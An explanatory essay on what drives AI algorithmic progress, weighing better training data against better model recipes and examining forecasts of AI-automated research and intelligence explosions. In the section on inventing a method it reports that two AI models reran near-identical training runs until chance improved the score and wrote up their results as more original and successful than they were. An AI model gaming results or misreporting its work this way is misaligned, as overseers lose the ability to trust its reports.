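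Distillation therefore helps followers more than leaders. If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, others can distill the resulting model to match it with less compute, but Epoch AI notes that this does not let anyone surpass it with the same 10^25 FLOP. The measured gains can still continue for years. Byrnes said that a student of fixed size gets better whenever its teacher does, in reply to a reader who argued that distillation improves small models only once, when developers first adopt it. So small models can appear to get steadily more efficient because others keep training larger ones.

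### Seven recipes and seven data collections

Millidge proposed training an older and a newer model recipe on both older and newer data, with the same compute, to see whether the recipe or the data mattered more. He guessed that the data would. Patel and Han published a larger version of this experiment in September 2026.

The comparison uses one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in their optimizers, normalisation, activation functions and other parts. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, Ultra-FineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

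Patel and Han trained combinations of these recipes and collections at five budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and looked for the best model size in each case. Every model used the same tokenizer and passages of 2,048 tokens. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate a gain, they took the score of a 2019 recipe or collection and found the least compute a later one needed to match it.

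At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a gain of 12.0x and better models 3.7x. On a log scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain. The one-standard-deviation ranges are about 9x to 15x for data and 2.8x to 4.6x for models. The researchers expect the real uncertainty about models to be larger, because they tuned little besides the learning rate. OLMo 2 may have had an advantage because its developers had published good settings for small models.

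Newer recipes and datasets did not always do better. The recipe for GPT-NeoX did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, though this may be noise. The Pile, a newer dataset, did much worse than OpenWebText. It contains medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, which probably help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a benchmark about law or programming.

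### Sharing out the joint gain

The two gains multiply to 44x. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 model and data directly with the 2025 model and data, they found a joint gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years.

Their finding that the effects of data and models are mostly independent seems to conflict with this, but it concerns benchmark scores at a single compute budget. They trained each of the 49 combinations once, with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and predicted every score by adding a fixed number of points for the model and a fixed number for the data. This explained 88 percent of the variation, and the rest is noise and interaction between model and data.

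Two improvements can each add the same number of points whether or not the other is present, even though their compute savings do not multiply. Suppose that, at some compute budget, new data adds 8 points to a score and a new model adds 2, whichever data it uses. Suppose also that ten times as much compute adds 4 points with the old data but 8 with the new. On a log scale, the model's 2 points are then worth half of a tenfold increase in compute on the old data, or 3.2x, but only a quarter of one on the new data, or 1.8x. The new data alone saves 10x, so the joint gain is about 18x, while the separate gains multiply to 32x. Patel and Han do not say that this happened, and noise could also explain part of their shortfall.

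Because of the shortfall, data's share depends on the order in which one adds the improvements. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, the joint 15x divides as follows:

| Method | Credit to data | Credit to models | Data's log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first, then models | 12.0x | 1.25x | 92% |
| Models first, then data | 4.1x | 3.7x | 52% |
| Shapley value | 7.0x | 2.15x | 72% |

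Better data contributes more than better models each time, but when the models' contribution is counted first, the difference is well within the margins of error. Two thirds is a reasonable summary of data's share of the gain, though the measurements are consistent with anything from half to nine tenths.

The experiment also covers only part of Millidge's argument. Most of the collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Patel and Han did not test expert data, synthetic data or new sources, so data's real contribution could be larger than they measured.

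However, Patel and Han think 3.7x understates what model research achieved. Much of that research made larger training runs possible, or helps more at larger scales or with longer passages, and their small experiments miss these benefits. Their models also all used the same tokenizer, which excluded any gain from better tokenizers. The nanoGPT speedrun suggests a higher figure too. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates progress at about 1.6x a year with the data and model size fixed, compared with 1.24x for Patel and Han's models. Over six years, 1.6x a year would compound to about 17x. But the speedrun measures loss, and its contestants tuned everything for one small model and one body of text.

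### Whether filtering still helps large models

Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, and junk in its training text wastes some of it. A large model can absorb the junk and still learn from whatever is useful in it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which developers must repeat many times in training.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran small experiments on 670 million tokens taken at random from Common Crawl. They compared training on all the tokens with training on what each of five common filters left, repeating the text as often as it helped. The strictest filter kept about 2 percent. For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filters seemed likely to stay ahead of the unfiltered text however long training lasted. For models with 330 million or more, the unfiltered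 text eventually beat all five. Larger models even benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a collection of realistic size (240 trillion tokens), training on unfiltered data could work better than using a standard filter once the compute budget reaches about 10^30 FLOP. That is 10,000 times the 10^26 FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. The result is a good reason to expect looser filters as budgets grow, but not a reason for today's developers to stop filtering.

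Filtering also remains useful in experiments at intermediate budgets. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple trained more than 500 models with 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, up to a thousand times Patel and Han's largest budget. They ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the closest matches. This gave a gain of 4.7x over the unranked pages and 2.1x over DCLM-Baseline, a strong public data set. The best share of pages to keep rose from 3 percent at 10^20 FLOP to an estimated 30 percent at 10^23. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports no clear trend of this kind with a related method and attributes the disagreement to the Apple team's extrapolation.

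The Apple experiment also shows how much the measured gain from better data can depend on the test. Models trained on pages chosen to match the ten test benchmarks did best on those benchmarks but lost some broader ability. When the researchers instead matched pages to 39 other benchmarks, the models did at least as well as the baselines on the original ten. Matching pages to the test benchmarks therefore made the gain larger but did not account for all of it.

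### Byrnes's accounting for nanochat

Byrnes divides progress in language models into five categories:

- changes to the learning algorithm, such as new network designs and optimizers;
- methods that make long passages practical;
- optimizations for particular hardware or a particular training setup;
- better data, including distillation;
- changes that a measure of efficiency does not capture well, such as training on human feedback, reasoning, images and the use of tools.

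He checked this scheme against nanochat, the small model that matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy explains the comparison. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at $8 per chip-hour. Nanochat takes about three hours on eight Nvidia H100s to reach a slightly higher average over 22 benchmarks. Karpathy's longer account, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, credits hardware, software, algorithms and data, but does not divide the saving among them. Byrnes suggests this division:

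| Source of the saving | Factor | Log share of the 600x | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% | General trend of 30 percent a year |
| Learning algorithm | 5x | 25% | Guess |
| Optimizations | 2.5x | 14% | Guess |
| Better data | 8x | 33% | Guess |

Only the hardware factor comes from a calculation, and even that uses an average trend rather than the prices of these chips. Byrnes chose the other three so that the total would come to 600x, and he says he did not check them in detail. If the learning algorithm contributed 10x instead of 5x, data would need to contribute only 4x. The table therefore illustrates how the categories could fit together, but it adds no independent evidence of how much of the gain comes from data.

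Karpathy's reason for giving data the largest factor is still sound. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas he used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so educational text should help. Excluding hardware, the total gain is 100x, and his 8x for data accounts for 45 percent of that on a log scale. Patel and Han measured a gain of 12.0x from a similar change of data on a similar kind of test, which makes 8x plausible.

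### Data work as a series of refinements

Much of the work behind better data resembles small refinement. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested one decision at a time as they built FineWeb, the larger collection from which FineWeb-Edu comes. They compared ways to extract text from web pages and remove duplicates, and picked a few useful filters from more than fifty candidates. In the process, they trained over 70 models that differed only in their data.

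Some sensible ideas for improving data failed. Penedo and colleagues expected to benefit from removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots of the web, but this hardly helped. Removing them within each snapshot separately worked better, which nobody could have known without training models on both versions. In one old snapshot, they found that removing duplicates across all snapshots had kept worse text than it threw away. The text it kept was full of advertisements and lists of keywords.

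Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, ran 416 experiments with fixed training recipes to build the DCLM-Baseline dataset. Their final model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B across 53 tasks, with 6.6 times less compute. The choice between two ways of removing duplicates changed scores by at most 0.2 points, while better text extraction added at least 2.5. Filtering with a trained model mattered most, and details of that filter moved accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 35 to 44 percent.

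If these steps count as small refinements, the view that small refinements drive progress regains much of the support it lost when gains were attributed to data. All of Patel and Han's recipes are Transformers, so nearly all of their 15x gain would come from refinements, some to the models and more to the text. However, this is not evidence of how much refinements contributed before 2019.

Other data work, such as having a model write its own practice problems, looks more like a change of method than deleting duplicate web pages does. One of Byrnes's commenters would count synthetic data as algorithmic progress, because a better algorithm produces it. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned from games it played against itself. The same commenter notes that practice environments were of no use to language models until developers had worked out how to train the models with reinforcement learning.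 The environments and reinforcement learning depend on each other, so any division of credit between them is partly arbitrary.

Nobody has published a record of data improvements as detailed as the speedrun's log, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the few largest steps. Nanochat's leaderboard offers some evidence. Between January and March 2026, three changes cut its training time from 3.04 to 2.02 hours. The first combined lower numerical precision with a slightly larger model, and the second used larger batches. Each gave a speedup of about 1.05x. The third replaced FineWeb-Edu with ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and gave 1.37x, about three quarters of the total speedup on a log scale, though the final score was slightly lower. The leaderboard lists this as one step, but building a dataset can involve many separate decisions, such as those tested with 70 models for FineWeb.

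## What the answer changes in forecasts of AI-driven research

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do AI research, and forecasters want to know how much this will speed up progress. Cotra's biological anchors forecast took the rate of algorithmic progress as given. In newer forecasts, AI systems can change that rate, so the results depend on what kind of work produced past gains.

If most gains came from small, testable changes, such as new activation functions or better filters for training data, AI systems that run experiments well could speed up progress soon. If progress depends on rare new ideas, thousands of copies of a system that cannot produce such ideas would add little. If the largest gains appear only in large training runs, a shortage of chips would hold back AI systems doing research as much as it would human researchers.

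### The returns to research

Forecasters usually start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version they use, ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. The return to research, r, describes how quickly this happens. Doubling the total research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 but rises by only 41 percent if r is 0.5.

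Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do each month. Each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before, but the systems now work 2^r times as fast. It therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long. If one doubling takes twelve months, the next three take:

| r | Next doubling | The one after | The one after that |
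|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

When r exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without more chips or people. Many forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. Taken literally, the last row implies infinitely many doublings in under three and a half years, so r would have to fall at some point.

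Forecasters estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, both on a log scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that both have tripled each year, which makes r equal to ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates that run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges include 1.

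### How growing compute can inflate r

This calculation attributes all efficiency gains to researchers. But if an innovation's gain grows with compute, larger training budgets also raised measured efficiency. AI systems working with a fixed number of chips would not have this second source of gains.

Figures that Tadepalli collects show how much this could matter. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7x a year is a log growth rate of 0.99. Staff at leading AI companies grew by about 2.4x a year, a rate of 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 1.15, so progress would accelerate. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, however, the innovations whose gains did not depend on compute contributed only 2.6x in eleven years, a rate of 0.09, which gives an r of 0.10. Each doubling of research would take 10 percent less time than the last in the first case, and almost twice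 as long in the second.

The low figure is too low because it doesn't count the invention of the Transformer as a result of research. Both calculations also compare efficiency growth since 2012 with staff growth since late 2022. If the number of researchers grew more slowly before then, both values of r should be higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite a smaller gap from the same experiments, with efficiency growing by about 1.5x a year for small training runs and 2.5x a year at the frontier. With research input tripling each year, r would be 0.37 at small scale and 0.83 at the frontier.

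### How strong the feedback has to be

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1. They set the strength of the last link, the return to research, at 1. From Epoch AI's capabilities index, they estimate that capability rises by about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7. To sustain the acceleration, each extra point would then have to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

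Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is from early 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, while meeting the threshold would require roughly a ninefold increase over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they expect each point to have a larger effect as models improve.

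This threshold depends on who gets credit for past gains. If r were 0.37 instead of 1, each point would have to raise research effort by about 42 percent. Cunningham and colleagues set the problem aside in their main calculation but discuss it in an appendix, where they consider an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A above 100 adds nothing until developers get more compute. If capability works this way, even a very capable automated researcher would soon need more chips to make further progress.

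They also reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they would soon have, and they couldn't have tested them. If compute stopped growing, they might instead look for better ways to use small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Past dependence on scale would then be weak evidence of what automated researchers could achieve with fixed compute.

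The nanoGPT speedrun gives this reply some support, since contestants made a small training run much faster once that became the goal. But they did so mostly through refinements, which are not evidence that research on a fixed supply of chips would keep producing innovations as valuable as the Transformer.

AI could also speed up some kinds of innovation much more than others. Suppose training requires two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model cheaper to run, and less with new network designs. Refinements could therefore come quickly at first, then slow down once the remaining costs come from processes that AI helps with less.

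### Efficiency and capability as separate limits

Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If large innovations need unusual ability, this assumption makes them look easier to automate than they are.

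He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow down the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

Capability and efficiency each have their own return to research, and both returns must exceed 1 for an explosion. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them, though he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. His firmer result is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing the true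 rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24 percent.

Tadepalli estimates that rate as a weighted average of four figures. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models at a fixed level of performance, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The rest is split equally among estimates from language models, image classifiers and the part of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction that does not depend on scale. The average is 0.92 a year.

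Averaging hides the most important disagreement, which is over how much past gains depended on growing compute. The draws come from a distribution centred on 0.92, and the scale-independent figure of 0.09 is almost six standard deviations below that, so the simulation almost never includes cases where nearly all past gains depended on growing compute. Tadepalli has a reason to give that figure little weight, since his model requires the efficiency of running AI researchers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues studied training. Still, anyone who takes their reconstruction at face value should consider the 49 percent too high.

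His high estimate for capability also applies better to refinements than to new ideas. He derives it from METR's time horizons by assuming that an AI system can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. That assumption is reasonable for writing and debugging code, but less so for new ideas, because an expert might need only an afternoon to write down an important one, and the hard part is having it. He also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which could be one of the tightest limits.

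### How much compute past innovations took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Nine took a negligible amount. Most of those nine were faster ways to do the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model, though they may need many chips.

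The cost of developing an innovation bears little relation to its value, as a comparison with the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured suggests:

| Innovation | Compute for the original experiments | Gain in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | Negligible over Adam |
| Transformer | 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP | About 6x over the LSTM in small runs, and growing with compute |
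| RMSNorm | 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP | 1.09x over LayerNorm |

The Transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips and less than a third of the compute used for RMSNorm. An innovation that brings its largest gains at large scale can therefore be discovered at small scale. This makes it more plausible that automated researchers with limited compute could find another such innovation.

But Barnett counts only the experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. He leaves out failed attempts, earlier research and the later, larger runs that showed whether a method kept working. Such runs were needed to show that the Transformer's lead grows with compute.

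He also estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if regulators had capped experiments at the compute used to train GPT-2, and about half if they had capped hardware at eight H100 chips. But among innovations that took more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount used grew by 2.53x a year (95 percent interval: 1.86x to 3.38x). If the trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. Compute per dollar improves by only about 1.3x a year, so developing a typical innovation is becoming more expensive.

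It is uncertain whether extra researchers can make up for scarce compute. Tadepalli cites a 2025 study by Whitfill and Wu that estimated how easily one can replace the other. On their scale, a value above 1 means that replacement is fairly easy, and 0 means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. They found 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but about 0 when they assumed that progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models. Automated labour could therefore speed up progress a great deal if small experiments are enough, but would help much less if researchers have to test ideas at close to the largest scale.

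### Choosing experiments

AI systems have become good at choosing experiments when the goal is clear and results come quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting training data and pretraining a language model. The AI system designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate, fixed coding agent wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

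Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40 hours. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the human experts. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's estimate of the chance that better choice of experiments alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive because it assumes that their tasks represent research at leading companies and that the trend will continue.

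One reason to doubt that assumption is that the quality of the models' final results did not accelerate, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. Models have become much quicker at matching experts' results, but their lead over experts in final quality has grown more slowly. TasteVal is strong evidence that AI can speed up the search for refinements. But because its tasks have fast, automatic scoring and fit on one chip, it does not test gains that appear only at large scale or ideas that change the problem.

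Results are weaker when the system also has to decide what to study. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to propose and rank small experiments that build on seven recent papers about language processing. Of 415 proposals, AI judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The models' first choices matched the judges' favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they did better than taking the first experiment on the list.

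*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers went on to study. The AI systems matched those ideas at about 18 percent of the human level. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them, they gave the lowest ratings to those that no human paper shared. This counts against the possibility that the match is low because current systems are already finding directions people have missed.

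### Inventing a method

Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking models to match a method they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Without internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find a new training method that improved on a strong baseline.

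Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. After the researchers adjusted for time, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how original and successful the results were.

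SDPO improves one stage of training and is far from a new paradigm, so the result suggests that the models struggle even with innovations much smaller than the Transformer. But SDPO is only one target. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better but still did not fully match SDPO. Part of the difficulty is therefore in carrying out an idea, which makes the test a less direct measure of originality.

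The nanoGPT speedrun allows a comparison between AI models and people on a task that suits refinement. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran several recent models on it without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked all resembled existing ones. In an earlier METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contestants kept finding speedups, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent.

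Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) explains this pattern by comparing research to an orchard where AI can pick apples only up to a certain height. When those run out, adding agents does not help until a better model can reach higher. Cunningham and Shetty place Muon among the higher apples because it came from original research, though it cut training time by only 21 percent when it first appeared. A small gain can therefore need a deep idea, so we cannot tell how many past small gains AI could have found just by counting them.

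Some easily found improvements are still valuable. An AI system called TTT-Discover improved by more than 15 percent on the best human version of a chip program used in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The engineers who set the task said the system's strategy was similar to those of the best human entrants but better executed.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

These tests each isolate a single skill, but a company can combine AI systems with its own researchers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes that division of work in November 2026, with AI agents writing code, running experiments and testing some of their own ideas while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

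METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of how much this arrangement speeds up progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

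The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4x when the analysis included other companies' models. The estimate is also weak evidence about work whose results are hard to score.

METR's finding is hard to reconcile with the view that extra research labour barely helps unless training runs grow faster. But the estimate covers everything that made the models better, so it cannot show whether AI found many refinements, helped people test a few larger ideas or improved the training data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster.

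A doubled pace also does not show that r exceeds 1. At any value of r, a large increase in research effort speeds up progress until the next ideas become harder to find. Such an increase is under way at OpenAI, which reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. The harder test will come when a company's research budget stops growing. The pace would then keep rising if r is above 1 and begin to fall if r is below 1.
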